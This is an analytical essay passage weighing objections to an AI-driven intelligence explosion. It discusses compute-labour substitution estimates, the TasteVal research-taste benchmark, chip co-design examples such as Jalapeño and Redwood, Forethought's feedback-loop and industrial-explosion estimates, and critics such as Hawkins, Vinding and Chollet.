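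ln(C/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

Here w is the average wage and p is the price of a unit of compute, so σ is the slope of the line through the data. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee rose by an even larger proportion. The estimated slope is 2.58, which means compute and labour are good substitutes. If so, a million automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by putting more thought into their research.

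The second version of the model measures experiments instead of raw compute. If a laboratory has to test its ideas on models nearly as large as its best one, each test takes more compute as the best model grows. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided a company's research compute by the compute it used for training, to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips were getting cheaper, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments. This suggests that labour is a poor substitute for experiments. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, at which extra labour without extra experiments achieves nothing.

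The gap between the two versions remains under most changes to the sample. For DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, the estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers the first estimate to 0.89, just below 1. With α at 0.5, that estimate would still allow research to go about 325 times as fast.

The most important data, those on research compute, are weak. Companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments that year used nine times as much compute as final training. The two sources may disagree partly because they count different things as training. Using the wrong ratio would not bias σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the true ratio changed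 over the years.

The assumption also makes the second version fit the data more closely. That version adjusts for training compute when it explains research compute per employee, but the assumption makes research compute a third of training compute. Its very close fit is therefore no reason to believe it. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were right, adjusting for training compute should not have changed σ, yet σ changed enormously. That is a reason to doubt the first version, but it does not show that the second is correct. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, describes their earlier findings as inconclusive.

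### Do experiments have to grow?

The two versions differ on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If experiments can stay the same size, better software reduces the compute each one needs. Each doubling of software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles the output at any value of σ, so the ceiling disappears. If experiments have to keep pace with the frontier, the ceiling remains, because better software makes the frontier model more capable in the same proportion as it reduces the compute each experiment needs, and the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Premise 1 is therefore strong in the second case but weak in the first.

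Davidson doubts that near-frontier experiments matter so much. Over the past decade the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can now run fewer of these experiments, yet progress has not slowed. This is a fair point about the world as a whole, but a leading company could have kept running as many by buying a larger share of the chips.

Laboratories already learn a good deal from small models by training several of different sizes and extending the trend to larger ones. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier's scale is reliable, a laboratory can run a thousand such tests with the compute of one full-scale run. But this is a one-time gain. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a fixed skill at extrapolating does not affect whether progress can keep accelerating. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting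 better at extrapolating, drawing conclusions from an ever smaller fraction of the laboratory's compute.

Some ideas also work only at a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that better methods made pretraining about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models, and 2.5 times for frontier models. A laboratory that tested only small models would have missed much of that gain, and one with a fixed stock of chips might never train models large enough to use the next such method. A more hopeful reading is that researchers found methods suited to large scale because they expected ever more chips. If the supply were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that work well with the chips they had.

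*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of training a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers who can still learn something from a model at that level can therefore run 700 experiments for the former cost of one. But experiments on a model as weak as GPT-2 may not show how a frontier model would respond to the same changes.

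Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute mixed because nobody knows whether the compute experiments need grows in proportion to the size of frontier training runs. Ho and Whitfill propose to find out by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They would also test how well methods developed on small models work on large ones, although only a few companies have enough chips to do this at full scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

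### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

A researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill, which AI researchers call taste, in 20 AI models released since 2023. It used eight research tasks, which are kept secret so that no model can train on the answers. In a published example that was not used in the test, the task is to find the best selection of web pages, in nine languages, for training a small language model.

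Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two AI systems to separate taste from programming skill. The model under test plays the Researcher, which describes an experiment in words, reads the results and decides what to try next, but can't write or run code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, does the programming. The Researcher has 40 hours of computing on one H100, a standard AI chip, within a total of 120 hours, and can run only one experiment at a time.

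Twenty-four recruited human experts also attempted the tasks, with at least two on each. They worked with the same programming model, under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. If the best human needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months from 2023 to December 2025, and has doubled every three months since then. Their final scores improved much more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period. So the speed at which models reach a good result has recently improved faster than before, without a matching acceleration in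 the quality of their final results.

In the production function, a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as 2.3 times the compute. At σ = 0.5, it would raise the ceiling on research speed from 2 to 4.6 but not remove it. For research to keep accelerating on fixed chips, taste would have to keep improving, or some other saving in compute would have to replace those improvements.

One experiment in *TasteVal* comes close to directly testing whether thinking can replace chips. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or received the next result. It searched the literature more widely, wrote down predictions before seeing results, and listed the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. It used its chip time about 1.4 times as efficiently as at its normal maximum effort, and cost 53% more. The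 interval around that estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, which includes 1, or no gain. This is the kind of substitution that Davidson expects, though the measured gain is modest.

Predicting results would save even more computing power, since nobody needs to run an experiment whose outcome they already know. When the best models predict an experiment's score from the task, the proposed experiment and the results so far, they close about half the gap between the error of a naive guess (that the score won't change) and the smallest error that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030.

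Eight tasks can show that models have become much better at using a small amount of compute on a well-defined problem, but they can't establish how large the advantage is. A model's multiplier often differs between tasks by a factor of ten or more, so a different set of eight could change the average a lot. Jaffe and Sherburn trust the trend more than any single model's figure. The tasks also fit on one chip, so they don't test whether a small experiment predicts what happens in a frontier model, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ.

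The tasks are also better defined than real research, because each has a quick, reliable score and someone else has already chosen the problem. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, but with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant, and the human baseline came from the easier version. Models were also worse than the best people at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

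None of the 540 model submissions examined contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. In attempts with a multiplier of 0.5 or more, most submissions combined several published methods. The human experts didn't invent any new components either, so a task of this size may not require them. But if progress on fixed chips comes to depend on new ideas, we can infer little from these results about how well AI would do.

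Anthropic built a different kind of test, TASTE, in which a model chooses the better of two proposals for AI safety research and scores a point if it agrees with experienced researchers. Anthropic estimates that other researchers make the same choices as these experts only 77% of the time. TasteVal uses the outcome of the experiment to determine the correct answer, so its results are easier to use in a forecast.

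Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude, which had improved by 16 points. That works out at about 9% a point, below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. This calculation leaves out research taste. When Jaffe and Sherburn include it, they find that a laboratory with no human researchers would pass the threshold over most of the plausible range. If a third of the research budget still goes to people, progress sustains itself only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending, so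 a partly automated laboratory would probably fall short. Jaffe and Sherburn call their results naive extrapolations because they assume that taste improves as fast on frontier research as on their eight tasks.

### The time a training run takes

Even a laboratory with enough chips would have to wait for training runs and experiments to finish. Ho and Whitfill remark that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Each step in training a model starts from the result of the previous step, so adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. More chips also let a laboratory test more ideas at once, but an experiment that depends on the outcome of another can't start until the first has finished.

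Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stays at the levels Ho and Whitfill estimated and nothing else slows progress, it would be ten times as fast as today about a year and a half after full automation. A typical three-month training run started then would finish with methods two and a half years out of date, measured at today's pace.

Long training runs limit the number of new generations in a year, but the improvement from one generation to the next can still grow. To reach Davidson's threshold of a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute within a year, each generation would need nearly 18 times as much as the last if there were four generations, or 2.6 times as much if there were twelve.

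Better software can shorten training runs, but only by using gains that could otherwise make the model more capable. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level, the laboratory can train an equally capable model in six weeks, or spend the full three months on a more capable one. The laboratory can also reduce the delay by improving a finished model with further training and better scaffolding, and starting again from the beginning only occasionally. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much the time needed for training would slow progress, and consider it unclear how far either approach can reduce the delay.

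## How would an AI redesign its own chips, and how long would that take?

If a shortage of chips slows AI research, better chips would relieve it. According to premise 2 of the objection, getting them requires a single system that can redesign chips and programs together. Today separate teams of people do this work with growing help from AI, and it takes them years. They design the chips on computers, but then must wait for factories to make them and for data centres to install them.

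### From specification to data centre

Architects first decide what the chip should do well, how many arithmetic units and how much memory it needs, and how to connect them. Logic designers then describe every part in a hardware description language, which looks like a programming language but specifies circuits that all work at the same time. Software translates the description into millions or billions of simple logic gates, and layout engineers decide where to place the gates on the silicon and how to wire them together. Meanwhile, other engineers check the design by simulating the chip in huge numbers of cases and by proving mathematically that certain faults can't occur. When the layout is complete, the company sends it to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out.

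The manufacturer makes a set of masks, which work like stencils, and uses light to print the pattern of one layer on a disc of silicon. It then etches the pattern and repeats the process for dozens of layers. A packaging plant cuts the disc into chips and, for AI, usually mounts stacks of memory next to each processor. Engineers test the first samples in a laboratory before anyone installs the chips in large numbers.

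| Step | Where the work happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Computer | 3 to 6 months |
| Logic design | Computer | 6 to 12 months |
| Checking | Computer | Alongside the other design steps, until tape-out |
| Layout | Computer | 3 to 6 months |
| Manufacture | Factory | 3 to 5 months |
| Packaging and factory tests | Factory | 1 to 2 months |
| Tests of the first samples | Laboratory and computer | 3 to 9 months |
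| Installation | Data centre | Months for the first systems, a year or more for large numbers |

These times vary a lot between chips, and the steps overlap, so they can't simply be added up. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the industry for investors, puts the usual design cycle at 18 to 24 months and finds that AI is helping to cut it to less than a year. Checking takes much of the effort because a mistake in silicon can force a company to pay for new masks and wait months for another batch, whereas a programmer can often correct a program in minutes.

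OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a recent example of how long the whole process takes. It is an inference chip, meaning it runs finished models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) puts the time from initial design to tape-out at nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), analysts whom OpenAI invited to its laboratories, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024. Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that OpenAI halved the typical development time, but the size of the saving depends on the starting point used.

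On the longer count, tape-out came in late 2025. OpenAI was still testing the chip in August 2026 and planned to start installing it by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that the company expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027. That is roughly 16 months of design, then 14 months of manufacture, testing and preparation. If an AI had designed the chip in an afternoon, the total would have fallen from 30 months to 14, making the whole process only about twice as fast.

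A company can bring out chips more often than that by working on several at once. OpenAI has a second chip well into development and has begun on a third. But the overlap weakens the chip technology loop, because engineers have to settle much of the second design before the first chip is in use.

A new chip design also helps only in proportion to the number of chips installed. Replacing a tenth of the old chips with new ones that do twice the work raises total computing power by just 10%.

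### What a better fit gains

Much of the gain from co-design comes from moving less data. A chip sends a signal by charging and discharging a wire, and a longer wire takes more energy. Mark Horowitz, an electrical engineer at Stanford, estimated in 2014 that reading a 32-bit number from separate memory took well over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying two such numbers. According to *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), computers now spend more energy moving data than computing with it.

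Moving data also takes time. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* gives the example of a model with a trillion 4-bit weights, which take up half a terabyte. A group of 128 Jalapeño chips has enough memory bandwidth to read all the weights more than 2,000 times a second. With 8-bit weights, the same chips could read them only half as often. Shorter numbers also need simpler arithmetic circuits, and Jalapeño can do about four times as many 4-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones.

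A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values. The format gives each small group of numbers a shared scale, so the same 16 values can cover a wide range in one group and a narrow range in another. The network still has to work despite considerable rounding, and Tom's Hardware notes that the format may not be good enough for training. Chip designers therefore need to know early how much precision future models will need, and model developers can train their networks to work with less precision.

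Jalapeño's designers also divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own memory, so that programs can keep data close to the circuits that use it. OpenAI tested it on three openly available models against Nvidia's GB200 and GB300. At peak throughput, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt of rated chip power, and took between just over a quarter and about three fifths as long to answer. OpenAI was testing its own product, though it used a public benchmark.

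Software has been improving faster than that. If its efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimates, it grows 32-fold in the 30 months that Jalapeño took. This comparison somewhat understates hardware progress, because Nvidia's chips also improved during those months and Jalapeño's gain comes on top of theirs.

Chen and colleagues have a much larger goal for co-design. They want to make AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient within ten years by stacking memory and processors in the same block of silicon, doing some arithmetic inside the memory, and carrying more signals by light. They also want networks that need fewer and less precise calculations. Reaching the goal would mean doubling efficiency every year, which is slower than Forethought's estimate for software alone. The goal covers improvements in models as well as chips, so we can't tell from it how much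 would have to come from new hardware.

### The hardware lottery

The strongest reason to design chips and programs together is the hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds because it suits existing chips. Sara Hooker's 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* gives neural networks as one of its main examples. Researchers had the basic methods for training them by the 1980s, but the processors of the time were poor at doing many simple calculations at once, so neural networks did not succeed until researchers ran them on graphics chips decades later.

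An AI that improved only its programs could get stuck in the same way. Suppose a new kind of network would be ten times as efficient on a chip made for it but runs at a hundredth of the speed on today's chips. Experiments on today's chips would make the network look hopeless, so nobody would build the chip.

Yazdanbakhsh gives the example of Anton, a 2008 computer specialised for simulating molecules, which was 500 times as fast at that task as ordinary hardware of its day. AI is unlikely to get another jump of that size so easily, because its chips are already specialised. Specialisation can also go wrong. Two early supercomputer projects, the CDC 8600 and STAR, focused so heavily on processing long lists of numbers that they did badly at the other work real programs required. Today's chip designers run a similar risk if they guess wrongly about future models.

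Fitting a model to an existing chip is much quicker than redesigning the chip. Ricursive Intelligence, a company that uses AI to design chips, did this with a 65-billion-parameter language model, according to its *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. The company chose a simple network, in which every part works on every token, over the more common design that sends each token to a few specialised parts. The simpler network used 40% of the theoretical arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips without any specially written low-level code, so perfect use of the chips would be at most 2.5 times as fast. An AI could look for such gains without waiting for a factory, though this would favour model designs that suit Nvidia's hardware.

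### Help with single steps

The best-known use of AI in chip design is AlphaChip, which Google researchers led by Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie described in *Nature* in 2021. AlphaChip does one part of chip layout, placing large blocks such as memories. It uses reinforcement learning, placing one block at a time and receiving a higher reward if the finished layout has short wires and little congestion. The researchers found that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that took human experts months. Google has used it for several generations of its TPU chips.

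Other specialists disputed the result. A team at the University of California, San Diego, under Andrew Kahng rebuilt the method and found in 2023 that older techniques, including commercial software, often did as well or better. Igor Markov, a chip design researcher, criticised the original comparisons and the lack of public data. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not trained the program on earlier chips first, had given it far less computing power and had stopped its training too soon. Training on earlier chips was central to the method, but outsiders didn't have Google's chip designs to train it on. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is decent evidence that it helps Google's engineers, but weaker evidence that it beats the best alternatives. In either case, AlphaChip arranges circuits that people have already designed.

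AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to many kinds of programs, scores them with automatic tests, and builds on the best. It proposed removing unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit that multiplies grids of numbers, and Google adopted the change for a future chip after engineers had checked it. It also made an important piece of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. So one system has improved both a chip and the programs that run on such chips, but as separate small tasks that people had chosen.

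AI had a broader role in Jalapeño. It helped engineers explore designs, shortened the cycle of testing and revision, and shrank the arithmetic circuits so that more of them fit on the chip. OpenAI's models then helped program the finished chip. For selected parts of one language model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code from human experts. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had also improved hardware from AMD, another chip maker, and designs for RISC-V cores, which are processors built to an open standard.

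Commercial design software is moving in the same direction. In *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, Downing (2026) describes a product with seven specialised AI agents that work alongside the customer's own. In *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, Downing finds that such agents from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens decide what to try, but all still depend on the companies' older tools to carry out and check the exact calculations.

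Lack of data holds back further automation. Huxiu notes that chip companies keep most real designs to themselves, and Forethought says specialists pass much of their expertise to one another without writing it down. Ricursive Intelligence, founded by AlphaChip's creators, is trying to build a more complete system, and a private version of its language model runs its chip design platform. The company has released only the language model, so outsiders can't yet judge the platform by a finished chip.

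### Designing a whole chip

The nearest thing to co-design by one AI system is Redwood, a small AI chip design for robots, drones and similar devices. Its developer, Architect Labs, announced in August 2026 that two human architects had written a specification and its AI system had designed and checked everything else in under two weeks. Wallstreetcn's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！* adds that the AI wrote the logic, the checks, the drivers and the low-level programs together. The AI could move a job between software and a dedicated circuit whenever that was more efficient. After most changes to the specification, it could redesign, recheck and reinstall the hardware within 48 hours.

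It could do this so quickly because nobody had to manufacture Redwood. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be rewired by loading a new file. An AI with FPGAs could redesign its hardware many times a week without touching anything, and could try out ideas that do badly on ordinary AI chips. But rewirable circuits are bulky and slow. Redwood runs at 250 million cycles a second on its FPGA, while Jalapeño runs at 1.7 billion. Architect Labs projects that a manufactured Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots. That projection is based on FPGA measurements, and these can't show whether a layout for manufacture would meet its speed and power targets.

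*IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) tests AI agents on the stages that Redwood's FPGA version avoids. Six agents had to take 24 digital circuits and 9 analog ones (which handle continuously varying signals, such as those from a sensor) from a written specification to a finished layout. Independent software then checked whether each circuit worked, obeyed the physical rules and met its requirements for speed and power. The final design passed these checks in 72 of 288 digital runs (25%) and 38 of 108 analog runs (35.2%).

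The agents' failures are more informative than their pass rates. They had trouble predicting how a choice at one stage would affect a later one, lost working designs while trying to improve them, and often couldn't fix faults that the tests had found. General co-design depends above all on predicting effects across stages, and a full AI chip has far more stages and interactions than these test circuits. Redwood shows what is possible in a favourable case, since Architect Labs chose its own project and reported a success. Wong's results are a better guide to how reliable current agents are.

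### The two chip loops

The time needed to develop a chip is only one factor in whether better chips could drive an intelligence explosion. Forethought also estimates whether each feedback loop would speed up once AI did all the relevant work, and how far it could go before reaching physical limits.

| Loops running | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
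| Software | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| Software and chip technology | About 75% | About 10¹⁸ times |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | About 90% | About 10²³ times |

Forethought estimates that, taken alone, the chip technology loop has about a 65% chance of accelerating and the chip production loop about an 80% chance. It calls these figures very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

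The estimate for chip technology is based on the industry's history. Each time total research effort on hardware doubled, the computing power that a dollar buys doubled about five times. Acceleration requires only a little more than one doubling, so returns could fall a lot and progress would still accelerate. Returns would probably be lower for an AI that added only more thinking, because the historical effort also included laboratories and equipment.

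Physical limits are also a long way off. Forethought expects that the present type of chip could become about 100 times as good, and that computing could improve about a millionfold before it approached Landauer's limit. This is the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the computer's temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less.

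The delays are a bigger problem for this loop than the returns. Suppose each generation of chips is ten times as good as the last, which would be enormous by past standards, and takes 14 months to go from tape-out to installation, as Jalapeño did. A millionfold gain would then take six generations, or seven years, even if the AI designed each one instantly. If each generation were only twice as good, it would take 20 generations, or about 23 years. AI might shorten the factory and testing stages too, and Forethought expects companies to start with design changes that don't require new factory equipment. The software loop can go through many rounds while new chips are being made and installed.

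The chip production loop has the longest delays, but the argument that it would accelerate is the simplest. If robots can build robots and everything else a chip factory needs, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots then makes growth accelerate, unless the difficulty of extracting raw materials grows faster than the technology improves. Forethought thinks this loop could multiply computing power about 100,000 times using energy available on Earth, and another billion times by capturing all the sun's output.

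One of Forethought's scenarios partly supports the objection. In it, AI software improves very quickly by a factor of about a thousand and then slows down. Later, the chip loops speed progress up again, though more gradually at first. The initial burst would not need new hardware, but going much further would depend on better chips or more of them.

### Hawkins and Vinding on the limits

Jeff Hawkins, the neuroscientist and inventor of the PalmPilot, has argued that even a machine able to redesign hardware would not set off an intelligence explosion. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies, quotes his analogy of a computer that can design faster computers. Hawkins says improvement might speed up for a while, but there are limits to how big and fast computers can be. He argues that exponential growth has to stop because it uses up exponentially more matter,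 energy and time.

The reply in the collection asserts, without support, that physical limits exist but leave room for enough intelligence to transform the solar system. Forethought's estimates make a better case. If chips can still improve a millionfold, ability could rise very rapidly before reaching a limit. Hawkins is right that intelligence won't become infinite, but an explosion in the sense of a rapid rise in ability doesn't require infinite intelligence. His point about time is harder to answer, because each generation of chips has to be made in a factory, however far away the limits are.

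In *When Machines Improve Machines*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding objects more broadly that machines have long helped to design better machines, and that this has produced steady growth instead of an explosion. He borrows an example from the software engineer Ramez Naam. Intel designs its new chips on computers that run on its existing ones, yet the company's growth slowed as it became larger. Vinding argues that even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware production and energy would soon become bottlenecks. Removing those would require advancing the whole economy, so the question becomes whether the economy can grow explosively.

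Intel's loop always included people, who did not multiply or think faster when the chips improved. In a fully automated loop, better chips would run more AI designers. This answers only part of the objection, because an automated chip designer would still depend, as Intel did, on suppliers, power stations and customers outside the loop.

In another essay, which critiques the case for making AI a priority, Vinding adds that most machines and energy technologies already work at 15 to 40% of their maximum possible efficiency. Their efficiency could therefore rise by a factor of 2.5 to 6.7 at most. This is a strong point about engines and power stations, but computing has far more room to improve. If chips did a thousand times as much work per joule, existing power stations could support a thousand times as much computing.

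Vinding's objection therefore applies best to the chip production loop, which needs mines, transport, energy and a lot of construction. It applies less to the chip technology loop, which can use existing factories and improve the chips they make. The software loop depends on the wider economy mainly to keep its chips powered and repaired. Vinding may be right that hardware would "soon" become a bottleneck, but at the speeds in Forethought's example, software could first improve thirtyfold in under a year, even while its progress was slowing.

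### Does one system have to do all of it?

A well-tested alternative to having one designer for everything is to fix a standard interface between hardware and software. Yazdanbakhsh contrasts IBM's Stretch, whose hardware and software teams developed everything together, with the company's next large project, System/360. For System/360, IBM fixed a standard set of instructions that every machine in the family would run. Hardware engineers could then change the circuits, and programmers could write software, without redesigning each other's work. Such a standard loses some performance, because neither side can take full advantage of the details of the other's design, but it makes a complicated project much easier to manage.

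Jalapeño is closer to Stretch in approach, since OpenAI designed the chip, memory, network and software around the same language models. But OpenAI developed it with Broadcom, and many engineers and AI tools worked on different parts. AI designers could divide the work similarly, with one specialising in layout, another in checking and a third in programming the chip. Premise 2 is too strong if it requires a single system with all these skills.

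Co-design makes better use of each watt and each square millimetre of silicon, and it offers a way out of the hardware lottery. An intelligence explosion could begin without these benefits, because AI can first improve its programs on the chips it has. It is more plausible that co-design would matter more later, if software came close to the best that existing chips could run and further gains required new combinations of chip and program. An AI could work out those combinations entirely on a computer and send the designs to human-run factories, as chip companies without their own factories already do.

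## Does an intelligence explosion need machines that act in the physical world?

Premise 3 of the objection is that redesigning chips and programs together takes competence in the physical world. This could mean that somebody has to build the new hardware, which an AI without hands can't do. It could also mean that a mind without a body can't learn enough to become very intelligent, however many chips it has. If only the first claim is true, an AI might still get the hardware built by directing people. If the second is true, even the software loop would stall.

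### People as an AI's hands

A technician following an AI's instructions can load silicon into a chip factory's machines, replace a worn pump and find out why a batch failed. Forethought describes how this could work across a whole factory. Workers would wear sensors, such as a phone with a camera and microphone, and the AI would give each of them advice. It would also use the recordings to improve the factory's procedures and coordinate many people on a complicated project, changing the plan as they go.

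The person does the manual work using the AI's knowledge. The AI has to understand physical things well enough to recognise a failing pump from a video, but it doesn't have to repair the pump itself. Premise 3 is therefore too strong if "competence" includes manual skill.

Forethought guesses that directing people in this way could raise physical output about tenfold. Ordinary workers would perform more like the best workers (a factor of about 2), firms would run more like the best firms (about 3), and people whose office jobs AI had taken over would move to manual work (about 2). These factors multiply to about 12, which Forethought rounds down.

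After that, output levels off because people can work only so fast, they need sleep, and a new worker takes nearly two decades to grow up. An AI that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person still has to wait for a technician to walk across the room.

The limit may not matter for some time, though, because a modest number of people can build many robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Making 10 million a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. Parts would run short before workers did. Each joint needs precise gears that trade a motor's speed for force, and the world now makes enough of them for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think production could plausibly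 reach 5 to 10 million a year by the end of 2030 if demand jumped at the end of 2027. They assume that ordinary people manage and staff the factories without help from robots.

People could also keep doing the jobs that are hardest for robots. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, describes an economy in which machines can do 19 out of 20 tasks. All the workers from those 19 could move to the remaining one, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. If output doubled every year, that would take a little over four years. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then, but does not establish that they will.

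### When robots build robots

To grow much beyond that, the chip production loop needs workers that factories can make. Forethought calls the result an "industrial explosion", in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, and divides it into three stages.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimated speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People | Output rises about tenfold, then levels off |
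| Autonomous robot factories | Robots and other machines | Robots double in about a year at first, then faster |
| Nanotechnology | Machines built at the scale of atoms | Doubling in days or weeks |

The robots don't have to copy themselves one by one. More likely, a set of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and together the factories and machines could reproduce the whole set.

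Forethought gets its figure of a year in two ways. One compares the value of a factory's buildings and machines with the value the factory produces in a year. In 2022, the value American manufacturing produced was about half the value of its buildings and machines, so it would take about two years to pay for a second set. Forethought guesses that AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four.

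The other calculation is for a humanoid robot that costs $100,000, works day and night, and does twice as much per hour as an average worker. It would do about $240,000 worth of manual work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But the $100,000 price leaves out the high cost of building new factories quickly. Including that cost raises the estimate to one or two years, though free planning by AI could halve it.

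Growth would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, each doubling would take about 0.79 times as long as the one before. If the first took a year, the number of robots would grow a thousandfold in about 4.4 years, compared with ten years if every doubling took a year. Across Forethought's whole range, it would take between 2 and 5.8 years.

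The fastest speeds in the table come from biology. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so animals with brains can reproduce that fast. This does not show that anyone could design a machine that reproduces as fast as a fly and also builds chip factories.

Forethought presents this as a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It found no trustworthy data on how quickly robots get cheaper. Its estimate for the first doubling is about a year in one passage and "a few years" in another. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

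Binder reaches a similar figure from government tables that record what 402 American industries buy from one another. The tables show how much steel, electricity and machinery it takes to make more of them. He uses them to calculate the fastest an economy could grow if robots did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. The economy would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them.

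Starting from today's economy, the first doubling would take several years, because there are few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Binder assumes no new technology in this calculation. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he adds changes such as cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, and his central estimate falls to four to eight months. The agreement with Forethought is weaker support than it seems, because Binder was one of the people who suggested Forethought's factory method.

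A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* doubted that makers of advanced chips could double their output every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by investing more in chips. The commenter still doubted that more investment could overcome the delays in such a complicated industry. Another forum user, sharing a podcast interview with Binder by Moorhouse (2026), wrote that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, since the calculation assumes that AI can already do every job.

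The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise economic growth, while automating research alone might not. So the claim that machines must be able to build things is quite strong when it concerns the size of the economy, but weaker when it concerns AI ability. Forethought expects the industrial explosion to contribute to the intelligence explosion only later, by supplying more energy and chips.

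### Chollet and Yudkowsky on minds and bodies

François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used tool for building neural networks, argues for the claim about learning in his essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

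Chollet thinks intelligence belongs to a system that includes a brain, a body, its surroundings and a culture. He imagines a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus. The brain is suited to hands that grab and eyes in a moving head, so it might never learn to control eight arms, and might not survive more than a few days. He adds that children who grow up outside human society don't develop human intelligence or learn to speak later. On this view, improving only the brain would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. For intelligence to grow, the mind, the senses and the environment would have to develop together.

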